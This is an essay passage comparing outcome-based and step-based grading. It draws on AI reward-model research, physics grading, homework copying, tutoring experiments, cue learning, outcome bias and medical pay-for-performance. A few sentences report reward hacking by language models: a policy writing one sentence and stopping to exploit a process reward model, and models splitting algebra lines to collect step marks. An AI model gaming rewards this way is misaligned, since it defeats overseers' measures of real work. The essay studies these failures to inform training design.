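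Rewarding only the reasons failed differently, because the grader began to give verdicts that contradicted its own analysis. DeepSeek's design also rewards both the reasons and the verdict, multiplying their scores so that a low score on either keeps the total reward low.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that models very rarely reached right answers through invalid reasoning on MATH-500, but graders choosing between two responses often made the right choice with a flawed critique. The paper attributes the low rate in mathematics to the enormous number of possible answers, which makes a lucky one unlikely. A grader choosing between two responses will be right half the time by guessing, so training a judge on verdicts alone rewards lucky guesses, as training on multiple-choice questions does.

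### When experts disagree

Experts usually agree on whether a proof is valid, so a grader of proofs can learn from them. Learning to grade research proposals is harder. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety rated them from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings.

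Before discussion, a researcher's preference matched a colleague's 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion alone didn't raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. But agreement was 68% among preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion.

The team built the test from pairs of proposals that one researcher had rated at least two points apart with strong confidence. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. Other researchers agreed with the chosen preference an estimated 77% of the time. These were unusually clear cases, and experts would agree less often on proposals in general. Anthropic explains that human judgement has to serve as the truth on tasks this hard to verify, so the team looked for cases where people agree.

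Claude Fable 5 did best, matching the preferred choice 60% of the time, and the other models ranged down to about 41%. With only 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so none of the others was clearly better than chance, and even Fable 5's lead over chance was slight.

The researchers' recorded discussions show why it is hard to give a proposal one grade. In 17% of disagreements, someone had misread the proposal, and in 9% someone didn't know of relevant earlier work. More careful grading could fix those. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts that only an experiment could settle, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases. In 21%, the researchers weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently. Separate marks for each part of the proposal would reveal the last kind of disagreement, but someone would still have to decide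 how much each part counts.

Swapping the order of two proposals could move a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how closely a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

A bias like that matters more for training than random error, which averages out over many responses. A policy trained on these verdicts would learn to echo the question.

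The test may understate what both the researchers and Fable 5 can do. A reader of the LessWrong post on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 wrote little reasoning and had no web search. Fable 5 did do better with more reasoning, scoring 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest.

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in a much larger collection of 1,099 machine-learning proposals, reconstructed from conference submissions. It compared models' judgements with reviewers' soundness scores. Leading models approved weak proposals 74% of the time. Harsher instructions mostly replaced wrong approvals with wrong rejections.

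Models do much better when an experiment can settle the question. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts eight open-ended research tasks that required them to design experiments and draw conclusions from the results. To reach the same score, the best expert attempts used an estimated 2.3 times as much computing for experiments as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, although the estimate is imprecise (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Running experiments is a different skill from judging proposals in advance, so comparing the two tests doesn't isolate the effect of having a measurable result. A developer could use such results as a reward without needing experts to agree, but that reward would again leave the reasoning behind each experiment ungraded.

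## How do students work when only the final answer counts?

Many physics instructors tell students to show their working, then mark in a way that can discourage it. In *Grading student problem solutions*, Henderson, Yerushalmi and colleagues (2004) asked 30 instructors in Minnesota to mark five solutions to a test problem from 0 to 10. Two of the solutions reached the right number. Student D explained the method in detail but made two mistakes that cancelled out, as in response B to the pens problem. Student E wrote equations without any explanation. All of E's equations appeared in D's solution with at most trivial changes, so E may have reasoned the same way.

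Thirteen of the 30 instructors (43%) gave E the higher mark, twelve gave it to D, and five marked them equally. The interviewers had pointed out D's mistakes in advance, so no instructor gave D a high mark because they had missed them. A student who compared the two papers after class would have learned from those thirteen that explaining a solution loses marks.

### Who has to prove what

Henderson and colleagues analysed the interviews with six of the instructors, all from a research university. Most wanted to see reasoning but were reluctant to take marks off work that might be right. Five credited students with sound thinking that the students hadn't written down. The researchers describe the resulting conflict as a question of who carries the burden of proof. Either the instructor must find a visible error to take marks off, or the student must show visible evidence of understanding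 to earn them.

| Instructor | Mark for D (explained, with errors) | Mark for E (unexplained) | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 4 | On the student |
| 2 | 9.5 | 10 | On the instructor |
| 3 | 6.8 | 9.2 | On the instructor |
| 4 | 10 | 7 | On the instructor |
| 5 | 7.5 | 10 | On the instructor |
| 6 | 9 | 9 | On the instructor |

Instructor 5 gave E full marks because the paper had the right answer and "elements of the right method", with nothing wrong in it. Instructors 3, 4 and 6 deducted marks from E for not showing reasoning but still believed E understood the physics. The six marks average 8.05 for D and 8.2 for E, so a student taught by all six would get no clear message.

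A process reward model (PRM) that looks only for errors can't penalise missing working, and neither can an instructor who deducts marks only for mistakes they can point to. One policy exploited this by writing a single opening sentence and stopping. A physics student can't go that far, because they still need the right answer.

Henderson and colleagues suggest two remedies. An instructor can give marks only for understanding the student demonstrates, or base a large part of the mark on the quality of the argument. Either way, D would get partial credit and E very little.

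The study measured how instructors mark, but did not follow students to see whether they stopped explaining. D's explanation also contained mistakes, so an instructor who preferred E might well have given full marks to a sound explanation. Students who are unsure of their reasoning risk losing marks by writing it down, even though they are the students whose reasoning a teacher most needs to see.

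### Copying homework that a program checks

Online homework systems usually check answers and record when students submit them, so researchers can observe what students do without asking them. *Patterns, correlates, and reduction of homework copying* (Palazzo, Lee and colleagues, 2010) used data from physics courses at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The researchers measured the time between a student opening a problem and submitting all the right answers. If this was too short for an average student to read the problem and type the answers, they counted the work as copied. This rule misses students who copy slowly, and it could wrongly flag students who solved the problem elsewhere before opening it.

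Most students copied less than 10% of their problems. Students who copied more than 30% started the semester with about the same ability in mathematics and physics as the rest, but were about three times as likely to fail the course. Students who copied problems that needed an algebraic answer dropped two standard deviations relative to other students on similar exam problems over the semester. Copying these problems had no significant relationship with how much students learned about physics concepts.

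Young-Jin Lee, one of the researchers, argues in MIT News' *Homework copying can turn As into Cs, Bs into Ds* that copying caused the decline. Copiers learned the topics on which they did their own homework, which makes a general lack of ability or interest a less likely explanation. But the researchers did not assign anyone to copy, and students who copied also worked differently in other ways. Two nights before a deadline, students who copied little had finished about half of the assignment, while frequent copiers had finished about 15%. Palazzo and colleagues conclude that students copied mainly because they had started late and were running out of time.

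A student who copies a correct homework answer gets the same immediate result as one who works it out, but does worse later in an exam that requires the skill the homework was meant to build. Similarly, a model that recalls an answer from its training text and attaches some working to it gets full reward.

Marking the steps would not have solved the copying problem, because a copied solution includes whatever working the original had. Students reported copying almost twice as much written homework as online homework. Copying fell from about 11% of online problems to under 3% as courses changed their teaching, software and grading. According to MIT News, the largest reduction came when one course replaced lectures with smaller, more interactive classes and more contact with staff. In another course, copying halved after staff made it harder to copy in the software and replaced a pass-or-no-record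 grade with A, B, C or no record. Several things changed together, so the separate effect of the grading is unknown.

The researchers also ran an anonymous survey with questions from earlier studies of cheating. Students admitted to about a third less copying than the software detected. This gap is a reason to be cautious about studies that rely on students' own accounts of how they work.

### How students say they prepare

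Much of the research on exam formats relies on students' own accounts of how they study. In *The influence of assessment method on students' learning approaches*, Scouller (1998) gave questionnaires to 206 education students whose course had both a multiple-choice exam and an essay assignment. Education researchers distinguish a surface approach, which aims to memorise and reproduce material, from a deep approach, which aims to understand it. Students reported using the surface approach more for the exam and the deep approach more for the essay.

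Students tended to do worse on the multiple-choice exam if they used deep strategies for it, and worse on the essay if they used surface strategies. If the strategies caused these results, memorising was a sensible response to this multiple-choice exam.

Scouller (2000), in *The Influence of Assessment on Student Learning*, describes three studies comparing essay assignments with a multiple-choice exam, a short-answer exam and an essay exam. Students reported more surface learning for all three exams than for the assignments. In the third study, both tasks were essays and a marker read both, so the format of the answer can't explain the difference. This undermines the conclusion that students think harder when someone reads their reasoning.

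The students' comments suggest other causes. Of the 162 whose answers Scouller analysed in the third study, 104 preferred the assignment, often because they had more time and could choose a topic. One wrote that not knowing the exam question made it impossible to study any part of the course in detail. Another preferred the exam because it took less preparation and could be done from lecture notes. A third student wrote that "markers expect a lower standard in exam essays".

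The method may also exaggerate the contrast, because students answered each question about both tasks side by side, which encourages them to describe the tasks as different. When 248 other Australian students imagined preparing for an exam, their reported approach depended on their subject but not on whether the exam was multiple-choice or an essay.

### Feedback on answers, steps and parts of steps

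Tutoring experiments give better evidence because they measure what students can do afterwards. Kurt VanLehn, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, reviewed these experiments and grouped the tutors by how often they can respond. VanLehn (2011), in *Now that ITS are as effective as human tutors*, describes the groups as follows:

- **Answer-based:** the student works on paper and types in an answer. The program checks it and may offer a hint.
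- **Step-based:** the student enters each step. In Andes, a physics program, students draw axes and vectors and type equations, and the program marks each entry right or wrong.
- **Substep-based:** the program can also discuss the reasoning that leads to a step.
- **Human:** the tutor can respond at any point.

In one of VanLehn's examples, 40% of the apples in a basket have worms and 25% are rotten, independently. The student has to find the chance that an apple has a worm but no rot, which is 0.4 × 0.75, or 30%. If the student multiplies 0.4 by 0.25 instead, an answer-based program can only mark the resulting 10% as wrong. In VanLehn's dialogue, the human tutor catches the problem earlier, when the student writes the event as "worm and rot", and tells the student to check the "rot".

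The review compared every type of tutoring with every other type. Each cell below shows the average advantage of the row's tutoring over the column's alternative, in standard deviations of test scores. The brackets show the number of comparisons and the share that found a statistically reliable difference.

| Tutoring | Over no tutoring | Over answer-based | Over step-based | Over substep-based |
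|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-based | 0.31 (165; 40%) | – | – | – |
| Step-based | 0.76 (28; 68%) | 0.40 (2; 50%) | – | – |
| Substep-based | 0.40 (26; 54%) | 0.32 (6; 33%) | 0.16 (11; 0%) | – |
| Human | 0.79 (10; 80%) | −0.04 (1; 0%) | 0.21 (10; 30%) | −0.12 (5; 0%) |

Compared with no tutoring, an effect of 0.31 moves an average student from the 50th percentile to the 62nd, and an effect of 0.76 moves the student to the 78th. Human tutors do only slightly better, moving the student to the 79th. VanLehn notes that many people had believed human tutors achieve an effect of 2.0, which would move the student to the 98th.

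VanLehn concludes that step-based, substep-based and human tutoring are about equally effective, and that all three beat answer-based tutoring. The evidence for that advantage is weaker than it looks in the table, because only two experiments compared step-based with answer-based tutoring directly. The gap between 0.76 for step-based and 0.31 for answer-based tutoring comes from comparing separate experiments, with different students, subjects and lessons.

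Comparing two kinds of tutoring program through separate experiments against no tutoring can mislead. Measured that way, substep-based programs look 0.36 standard deviations worse than step-based programs, but in direct comparisons they were 0.16 better. Differences between the experiments evidently shifted the result by about half a standard deviation, which is as large as the apparent advantage of steps over answers. LearnLab's *Plateau study*, a plan for an experiment at a learning-research centre, notes that its researchers knew of no study that had directly compared human, step-based and answer-only tutoring.

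### Why steps help, and why smaller units add little

A student who learns only that the final answer is wrong has to work out which inference caused the error. VanLehn points out that this is much easier when the chain of inferences is short. A model trained on final answers faces a similar problem, since a wrong answer lowers the score of valid and invalid steps alike.

Weaker students are also less likely to notice their own mistakes. VanLehn's *What Do Human Tutors Do?* describes a study in which researchers divided students by how much they learned from worked examples. Negative comments, such as wondering whether gravity should cause an acceleration, made up 45% of what the students who learned most said about their own understanding, but only 15% for those who learned least. Without feedback on steps, the students who learned least would often carry on from a mistake, believing their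 work was correct.

LearnLab's *Interaction plateau* explains why feedback within steps may not help more than feedback on each step, even though it makes the chains shorter. Good instructors place steps close enough together that most students can eventually get from one to the next by themselves. Once a student knows which step is wrong, a short explanation is usually enough to fix it, and a longer conversation adds little.

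Several experiments tested this by changing only the way a program explained a mistake. Andes normally responded to a conceptual error with about a paragraph of text. A version called Andes-Atlas covered the same content in a dialogue, asking the student, for instance, what the acceleration is when velocity doesn't change. Of the three studies that matched the content properly, two found no reliable difference and one slightly favoured the text, but they had only 26, 21 and 12 students. With 26 students split into two equal groups, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.1 standard deviations. The average over all eleven comparisons is therefore better evidence.

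A larger project asked students to write short essays on questions such as whether the earth exerts a force on the sun. When an essay had a missing or wrong step, the student got help from a human tutor, one of two dialogue programs, or a text. All four kinds of help worked about equally well and beat reading a textbook by roughly one standard deviation. The one exception in seven experiments was that human tutors did better than the text when beginners used material written for more advanced students. Explaining the next step isn't enough if the steps are too far apart for the student.

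In the last two experiments, the researchers replaced the textbook with a text they had written themselves, and students who only read it learned as much as students who had a tutor. This result fits the theory less well. VanLehn isn't sure why it happened, but suggests that the readers were less tired because they finished much sooner. Some of the earlier advantage of tutoring may therefore have come from better explanations rather than from feedback on steps.

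In an experiment with three groups of 15 physics students, human tutoring raised scores by 1.31 standard deviations compared with ordinary homework, and a step-based program raised them by 1.01. LearnLab cautions that both also taught an effective problem-solving method, which the students doing ordinary homework may never have seen.

Human tutors might achieve more if they used their freedom differently. VanLehn reports that they rarely ask questions that could reveal a student's misconceptions and usually just teach the correct idea again. In one study, tutors acknowledged errors directly only 24% of the time, preferring pauses, hints and questions that let the student save face. Students also make little use of their freedom, and medical students in one set of tutoring sessions asked only about three substantial questions an hour. The results describe tutoring as people practise it, so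 better ways of responding within a step might still help.

Step-based programs also need someone to work out the steps in advance. VanLehn (2012), in *Intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) for online learning*, contrasts an essay on why the sky is blue with one on why the blues are popular. A program can check whether the sky essay covers the scattering of light, but nobody can list the steps of every good argument about the blues. Marking individual steps is therefore limited to much the same kinds of work for students as for models.

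### When to give the feedback

A tutor can respond to a wrong step at once, when the student asks, or after the whole problem. *Locus of feedback control in computer-based tutoring* (2001) compared these options in a program that teaches programming. One version pointed out each error immediately and required the student to correct it. Another pointed out errors immediately but let the student decide when to fix them. A third gave feedback only when the student asked. Immediate feedback on steps was the most efficient.

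This agrees with ten years of experience with similar programs for teaching programming, geometry and algebra. *Cognitive Tutors* (Anderson, Corbett and colleagues, 1995), a review of that work, reports that short, immediate error messages were the best form of feedback. It also reports that in early evaluations the programs usually, but not always, improved achievement significantly.

The best timing for feedback can change as students learn. Johnson, Reisslein and Reisslein (2015), in *Transitional feedback schedules during computer-based problem-solving practice*, gave engineering beginners feedback either after each step or after each complete problem. Some students stayed with one kind throughout and others switched partway. Feedback on every step throughout, or on steps first and whole problems later, was more beneficial than feedback only on whole problems, or on whole problems first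 and steps later. Students who moved from steps to whole problems also liked the program more than those who switched the other way.

Human tutors withdraw prompts and feedback as a student improves. The *ConsensusBench* experiments with models got their best results from a similar order, rewarding intermediate results first and only the final answer later. The reasons may differ. Students can practise finding mistakes alone once step feedback ends, whereas removing step rewards means a model is no longer penalised for unusual but valid routes.

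Feedback on individual steps can wait until the student has finished working. VanLehn describes a firefighting simulation that gives no feedback until the fire is out, then replays the student's actions and discusses the separate steps.

### Getting through the steps without learning

Feedback helps only if students think about it. The Hechinger Report describes a review of computer-based feedback, led by Van der Kleij, in which simply marking answers wrong was the worst method. In some cases, students who were told to try again learned less than students who got no feedback at all. They typically clicked through the other options without thinking until the computer accepted one. On a question with four options, this takes at most four clicks, so a correct final answer doesn't show what the student knows.

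Students can exploit hints too. In some tutoring programs the last hint is the answer, so a student who only wants to finish can keep asking for hints until it appears. If the program gives away the answer to each step this way, the student can complete an entire derivation without making any inferences. Models have collected step marks in other ways, such as splitting one line of algebra into three.

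The same thing can happen with a well-meaning human tutor. According to VanLehn, inexperienced tutors sometimes prompt students so much that the students make fewer errors but learn less. Anyone judging the session by the share of correct steps would rate it highly. Expert tutors tend to leave as much of the work as possible to the student, so the student makes more visible mistakes.

Students can also copy steps from a worked example. LearnLab distinguishes this from working out each step and then checking it against the example, which gives the student feedback on every line. In an example from VanLehn's chapter, a roller coaster drops 200 metres without friction. The printed solution gives kinetic energy as mass times speed squared, omitting the factor of one half, so it arrives at 44.7 metres per second instead of about 62.6. A student who copies the solution will repeat the mistake,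 but one who derives each step first might notice it.

VanLehn reports that students using Andes tend to copy examples. One remedy is to require a method as well as correct entries. Another program, Pyrenees, made students follow a fixed strategy: choose an unknown quantity, find a principle that contains it, write the equation, and add any new unknowns to the list. One group learned probability with Pyrenees and then physics with Andes, which didn't require the strategy. A second group used Andes for both subjects.

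The Pyrenees group scored 1.17 standard deviations higher on the final probability test and 1.28 higher on the final physics test. They were already 0.69 ahead on the physics test they took before using Andes, so only part of their final lead arose while they used it. Still, their advantage persisted after the program stopped enforcing the strategy. This is some evidence that controlling how students work can teach them a lasting habit, at least when the method is general enough to suit a new subject.

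### Rewards that a student can interpret

GRPO is designed to make the tokens in a response more likely when the response has a positive advantage, but praising a student isn't guaranteed to reinforce what they did. VanLehn cites a meta-analysis of hundreds of feedback experiments in which praise slightly lowered performance (an average effect of −0.17). Students may also dislike help they don't need, and some Andes users got little benefit from it.

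Students also work out what a teacher wants. Henderson and colleagues argue that students compare marks with classmates and trust the pattern they find over what the teacher has told them. GRPO changes a model whether or not the model represents the grading criteria. A student can infer those criteria from two marked papers, but can get them wrong just as quickly. Someone who sees E's bare equations score higher than D's explanation may stop explaining their work in every later course.

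Students can learn from explanations as well as from marks. When a student makes a conceptual error about acceleration, Andes shows a paragraph explaining the concept, and reading it once may be enough to prevent the mistake in other problems. A model that receives only a number needs many samples to learn the same thing.

The tutor itself offers the closest comparison with models. Cordillera, a physics program that teaches through dialogue, must repeatedly decide whether to ask the student for the next step or explain it. VanLehn reports that researchers first had it choose at random with 64 students and measured how much each one learned. They then used reinforcement learning, with the learning gain as the reward, to find a better rule for choosing. The 29 students taught under the new rule gained 0.84 standard deviations more than those taught with random choices. The random group came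 from the earlier round, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that a tutor can learn from learning gains alone when to make a student do the reasoning.

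## Can people learn good judgement from results alone?

The researchers who improved Cordillera could measure how much each student had learned. Doctors, lenders and investors often can learn only from results, which depend partly on chance. Psychologists have studied this kind of learning since the 1950s with a task called multiple-cue probability learning. *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies* (Holzworth, 1999) lists 315 publications on it.

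In one version, from 1965, each card showed a circle with a line across it and a pointer on its edge. The size of the circle and the positions of the line and pointer were cues to a number on the back. Participants guessed the number, and in the simplest condition they were then told only the correct number. Other participants were also told how strongly each cue was related to the number. The simplest condition is close to training on one score per response, because participants got no feedback on how they arrived at their guesses.

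### Learning from cues

People can do fairly well on results alone. Peterson, Hammond and Summers (1965), whose work Holzworth summarises, gave 57 people 200 trials with three cues. The researchers then compared the participants' guesses with the best possible use of the cues:

| | Best possible | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the strongest cue | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Weight on the middle cue | 0.33 | 0.33 |
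| Weight on the weakest cue | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Correlation between guesses and right answers | 0.83 | 0.73 |

The slightly wrong weights reduced accuracy only slightly. If the cues were unrelated to each other and varied equally, someone who applied the participants' average weights consistently would reach a correlation of about 0.82. Inconsistency was the larger problem. The participants' guesses had a correlation of 0.90 with a weighted sum of the cues, while a perfectly consistent person's guesses would have a correlation of 1. Multiplying 0.83 by 0.90 gives 0.75, so inconsistency accounts for most of the drop from 0.83 to 0.73.

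Telling people how the task works helps more than showing them results. In the 1965 card experiment, 72 students guessed better when they could compare their own reliance on each cue with the cue's true strength than when they learned only the results. Also showing them the results brought no further improvement. Hammond, Summers and Deane (1973) gave 30 students the result after every trial, information about the task, or both, and concluded that the results impeded performance. Thirty students is a small sample for a three-way comparison, so the evidence that results do harm is weaker than the evidence that they add little.

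Accurate results can still make judgement worse if people overreact to them. A participant who weighs the cues perfectly will miss on many cards, because the cues don't fully determine the number. Anyone who changes their rule after each miss will become inconsistent. Other experiments in Holzworth's bibliography support this explanation. Brehmer (1974) found that people applied their rules less consistently when the task was less predictable. Connolly and Miklausich (1973) added errors to the reported answers and found that participants did worse, mainly because they became less consistent.

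Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor (1989) reviewed the research to see which extra information helps. They separated information about the task, such as how strongly each cue predicts the answer, from information about the person's own judgement, such as how heavily they rely on each cue. Task information appeared to be responsible for the improvements. Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues (1992), in *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information*, tested this on 133 students who predicted how many games baseball teams would win. A week later, the students received one or more kinds of information, or none, and made the predictions again. Those who received task information did better than those who got no feedback. Information about their own judgement didn't help, either alone or added to the task information.

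Extra feedback often fails, however, when the cues and answers are categories, such as yes or no. In *The Effect of Different Types of Feedback in Multiple-Cue Probability Learning*, 972 people each made 300 predictions of this kind. No type of added feedback improved their performance, and every type except the percentage of correct answers made it worse. *The effectiveness of feedback in multiple-cue probability learning* reports three experiments in which feedback did help with such tasks if it let people work out which answer each cue made more likely.

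Diagnosis has the same structure, with symptoms as cues. Holzworth describes a made-up diagnosis task in which 60 students could not work out the best weights for the symptoms from experience, although they could report the weights they were using. Medical students may gain more from examining their own reasoning. Chamberland, Setrakian and colleagues note that students' diagnostic reasoning improves when they explain cases to themselves, even without feedback, but that the evidence on adding feedback to these explanations is conflicting.

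### What a result leaves out

A single bad result can't show whether the learner misunderstood the task, understood it but applied that understanding badly, or was unlucky. *Learning from Feedback* similarly notes that a result mixes information about the task with information about how well the person is doing.

More cases would help, but most people see too few. Suppose one treatment works for 70% of patients and another for 60%. If the two groups of patients are otherwise alike, a doctor would need about 350 patients on each treatment to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual statistical standard. At five new patients a month on each, that would take nearly six years.

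A doctor also never sees what the other treatment would have done for the same patient. If nearly everyone with a minor infection recovers without treatment, a doctor who prescribes antibiotics to all of them will see nearly all recover, and may credit the drug. A single score in GRPO is similarly hard to interpret because scores vary, but GRPO can sample many responses to the same question and compare them.

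Ignoring a result can therefore be sensible. *When feedback is ignored* describes a realistic exercise in which 17 security analysts judged stocks and received results that neither explained past performance nor helped predict the future. The better analysts were more likely to ignore these results. The study is too small to establish whether ignoring the results made them better or whether better analysts recognised the results as useless.

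### Grading a decision by how it turned out

Knowing the result of a decision changes how supervisors and reviewers judge it, which makes it harder for them to correct for luck by judging the decision instead of the result. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate the quality of the thinking behind medical decisions, from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have an operation that would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. The students saw the same decision twice, far apart in the questionnaire, once with a success and once with a failure.

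| Decision | Mean rating after success | Mean rating after failure |
|---|---|---|
| Physician chooses heart surgery | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Patient chooses heart surgery | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Physician chooses liver surgery | 0.45 | −0.30 |
| Patient chooses liver surgery | 1.05 | 0.35 |
| Physician chooses a test, which indicates disease A | −0.07 | −1.30 |
| Physician chooses the same test, which indicates disease B | −0.22 | −1.35 |

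The last two rows are the most revealing. A patient was equally likely to have disease A or B, and the physician had to choose between two tests before operating. Surgery for A always works, while surgery for B works a third of the time. The first test correctly identifies 92% of A cases and 80% of B cases. The second identifies 86% and 98%. If operating for the wrong disease always fails, the chance of a cure is

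first test: ½ × (0.92 + 0.80/3) = 59.3%

second test: ½ × (0.86 + 0.98/3) = 59.3%

The two choices are exactly equal, so the right rating was 0 whatever happened next. The students gave a rating close to 0 after a success, but they rated the same choice as a mistake after a failure.

Taking results into account is sometimes reasonable. Baron and Hershey point out that if a grader doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision. Results can also improve someone's estimates for similar decisions later. The experiment tried to exclude both uses by giving the students all the relevant information the decision-maker had and asking about a single decision.

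Many students remembered their first rating and repeated it, which probably made the effect look smaller. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) avoided this by showing each of 692 people only one version of the heart case. People rated the decision 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher after a success than after a failure, depending on who had made it. Even people who said that results should not count rated the successful decision 0.64 standard deviations higher.

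Specialists do the same in their own field. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 practising anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases that had ended in injury. They wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Each anaesthetist saw one version of a case and rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

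Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28. Severity significantly affected the ratings in 15 of the 21 cases. Some of the shift may have been reasonable, because a permanent injury could suggest a lapse that the short case summary left out. But a reviewer who reasons this way still blames an anaesthetist for something nobody observed.

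More information doesn't necessarily remove the bias. In an experiment in *Understanding Outcome Bias* (Brownback and Kuhn, 2019), people judged how much effort a worker had made. Luck affected their judgements even though they could see the effort perfectly. Letting them choose whether to see the irrelevant information about luck didn't help, because they didn't avoid it. Having an independent third party make the judgement didn't help either.

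PSNet, a patient-safety site run by a US government agency, recommends hiding the patient's outcome from reviewers and having an independent panel assess the care. The experiment on effort suggests that independence is not enough, so hiding the outcome matters most. When people mark a model's reasoning, it would also make sense to hide whether the final answer is right, because a marker who knows it is wrong may judge a sound step more harshly.

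### Answering for the method or for the result

People also behave differently depending on what they expect to answer for. Process accountability requires them to justify how they reached a judgement, while outcome accountability considers only whether the judgement was accurate. Researchers have generally preferred process accountability, partly because pressure for results can make people think less carefully and stick with failing plans.

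Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) compare the demand for results to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, which adds pressure but no guidance. In their experiments, people judged the attitudes of others, a task with known answers and little role for chance. Most such experiments lasted a single session, so participants had little opportunity to learn from their results. Explaining one's method doesn't reliably improve judgement even in the laboratory. One paper that found no benefit is titled *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*.

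A much longer experiment favoured grading by results. It was part of a forecasting tournament that ran from August 2014 to June 2015, sponsored by IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence. The 1,850 participants could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. All received the same 90-minute training in forecasting, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to be graded on accuracy, method, or an equal mix of both.

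The accuracy measure was the Brier score. For a question with two possible answers, it is

(p − x)² + ((1 − p) − (1 − x))² = 2(p − x)²

where p is the forecast probability of an event and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 75% scores 0.125 if the event happens and 1.125 if it doesn't, and lower is better. Over many questions, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability they really believe. The grade therefore allows for uncertainty in a way that a simple right-or-wrong mark does not.

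The researchers averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the averages, with lower scores being better. Participants graded on accuracy scored 0.28, those graded on both scored 0.30, and those graded on method scored 0.33. Always answering 50% on a two-option question would score 0.5. The difference between grading by accuracy and by method was smaller among individual forecasters, and a second measure of accuracy showed no reliable difference overall. But on both measures, the accuracy group started about level and did better on later questions, which suggests that its members learned more from experience.

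This doesn't show that people learn best from results alone, because the accuracy group had the same training in method as everyone else, much as the successful students in the cue experiments had information about the task. All three groups also learned how the questions turned out, so they differed mainly in which feedback counted and how detailed the accuracy scores were.

The method grade was also a rough measure of good reasoning. Half of it came from behaviour that had accompanied accurate forecasts in earlier years, such as updating often, including links and clicking on news stories. The rest came from other forecasters' ratings of the written reasons. A forecaster could raise either half without reasoning better, so a stricter grade for method might have produced a different result.

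Grading people on their method made the reasons they wrote more persuasive. Readers changed their own forecasts 10.6% of the time after viewing a reason by someone graded on method, compared with 8.2% for someone graded on accuracy. Across all groups, about 85% of those changes improved the reader's forecast, and the average improvement was similar whichever group wrote the reason. Organisations that need people to share what they know may value this even if the writers' own forecasts are slightly worse.

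### When results do teach

The tournament gave participants an unusually good chance to learn from results. They could answer more than 130 questions with clear answers over ten months, and those graded on accuracy received scores for an average of three resolved questions a month. The successful cue experiments gave even faster feedback. In another of the 1965 studies that Holzworth summarised, 29 nurses ranked three cues correctly within 20 trials. When the researchers secretly reversed the strongest and weakest cues, the nurses did not get the order right again until the third block of 20 trials.

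Learning from results works best when they arrive quickly, in large numbers and with a clear link to the judgement. Mathematics with checkable answers meets those conditions far better than clinical work. A program can check thousands of attempts at one problem in moments, while a doctor may wait months to learn how a patient fared and can never treat the same patient again from the same starting point.

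## How does medical practice change when clinicians are graded on results or on steps?

Health systems can grade clinicians on structure, process or outcome. Avedis Donabedian, a physician who helped found research on healthcare quality, distinguished these categories, and Herbst and Emmert (2017) used them in *Characterization and effectiveness of pay-for-performance in ophthalmology* to choose which payment schemes to review. For heart attacks, a structure measure might be whether a hospital has the equipment to reopen a blocked artery. A process measure is the share of patients whose artery it reopens in time, and an outcome measure is the share who die.

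Petersen, Urech and colleagues (2011), in *Design, rationale, and baseline characteristics of a cluster randomized controlled trial*, set out the case for grading doctors on steps and the case for grading them on results while planning a trial of bonuses for treating high blood pressure. Poor care often does no visible harm, so measuring steps can pick up differences in quality that outcomes miss. Outcomes also depend on things outside a doctor's control, such as whether patients take their tablets. But a doctor who earns a bonus only for prescribing the recommended drug may stop checking whether the patient's blood pressure comes down.

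### Three ways to improve a death rate

Some doctors treat much sicker patients than others, so a fair comparison of death rates needs risk adjustment. Analysts use a statistical model of age, diagnoses and other recorded facts to predict how many of a surgeon's patients would die under average care. A common formula is then

risk-adjusted rate = (observed deaths / expected deaths) × average death rate

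Suppose a surgeon has 100 patients. Surgery carries a 2% risk of death for 80 of them and a 15% risk for the other 20, so on average 4.6 die. The records leave out some of what makes the 20 so ill, so the risk-adjustment model estimates their risk at only 10% and predicts 3.6 deaths among the 100 patients. The surgeon's adjusted death rate is the ratio of actual to predicted deaths multiplied by the overall average rate. If that average is 3%, the adjusted rate is 3.8%. The surgeon can lower this rate to 3.0% in three ways. The last column assumes that a quarter of the sicker patients would die without surgery.

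| Change | Deaths after surgery | Expected deaths | Risk-adjusted rate | Deaths among all 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 | 3.6 | 3.8% | 4.6 |
| Better care | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.0% | 3.6 |
| Refusing the 20 sicker patients | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.0% | 6.6 |
| Recording more of the patients' illnesses | 4.6 | 4.6 | 3.0% | 4.6 |

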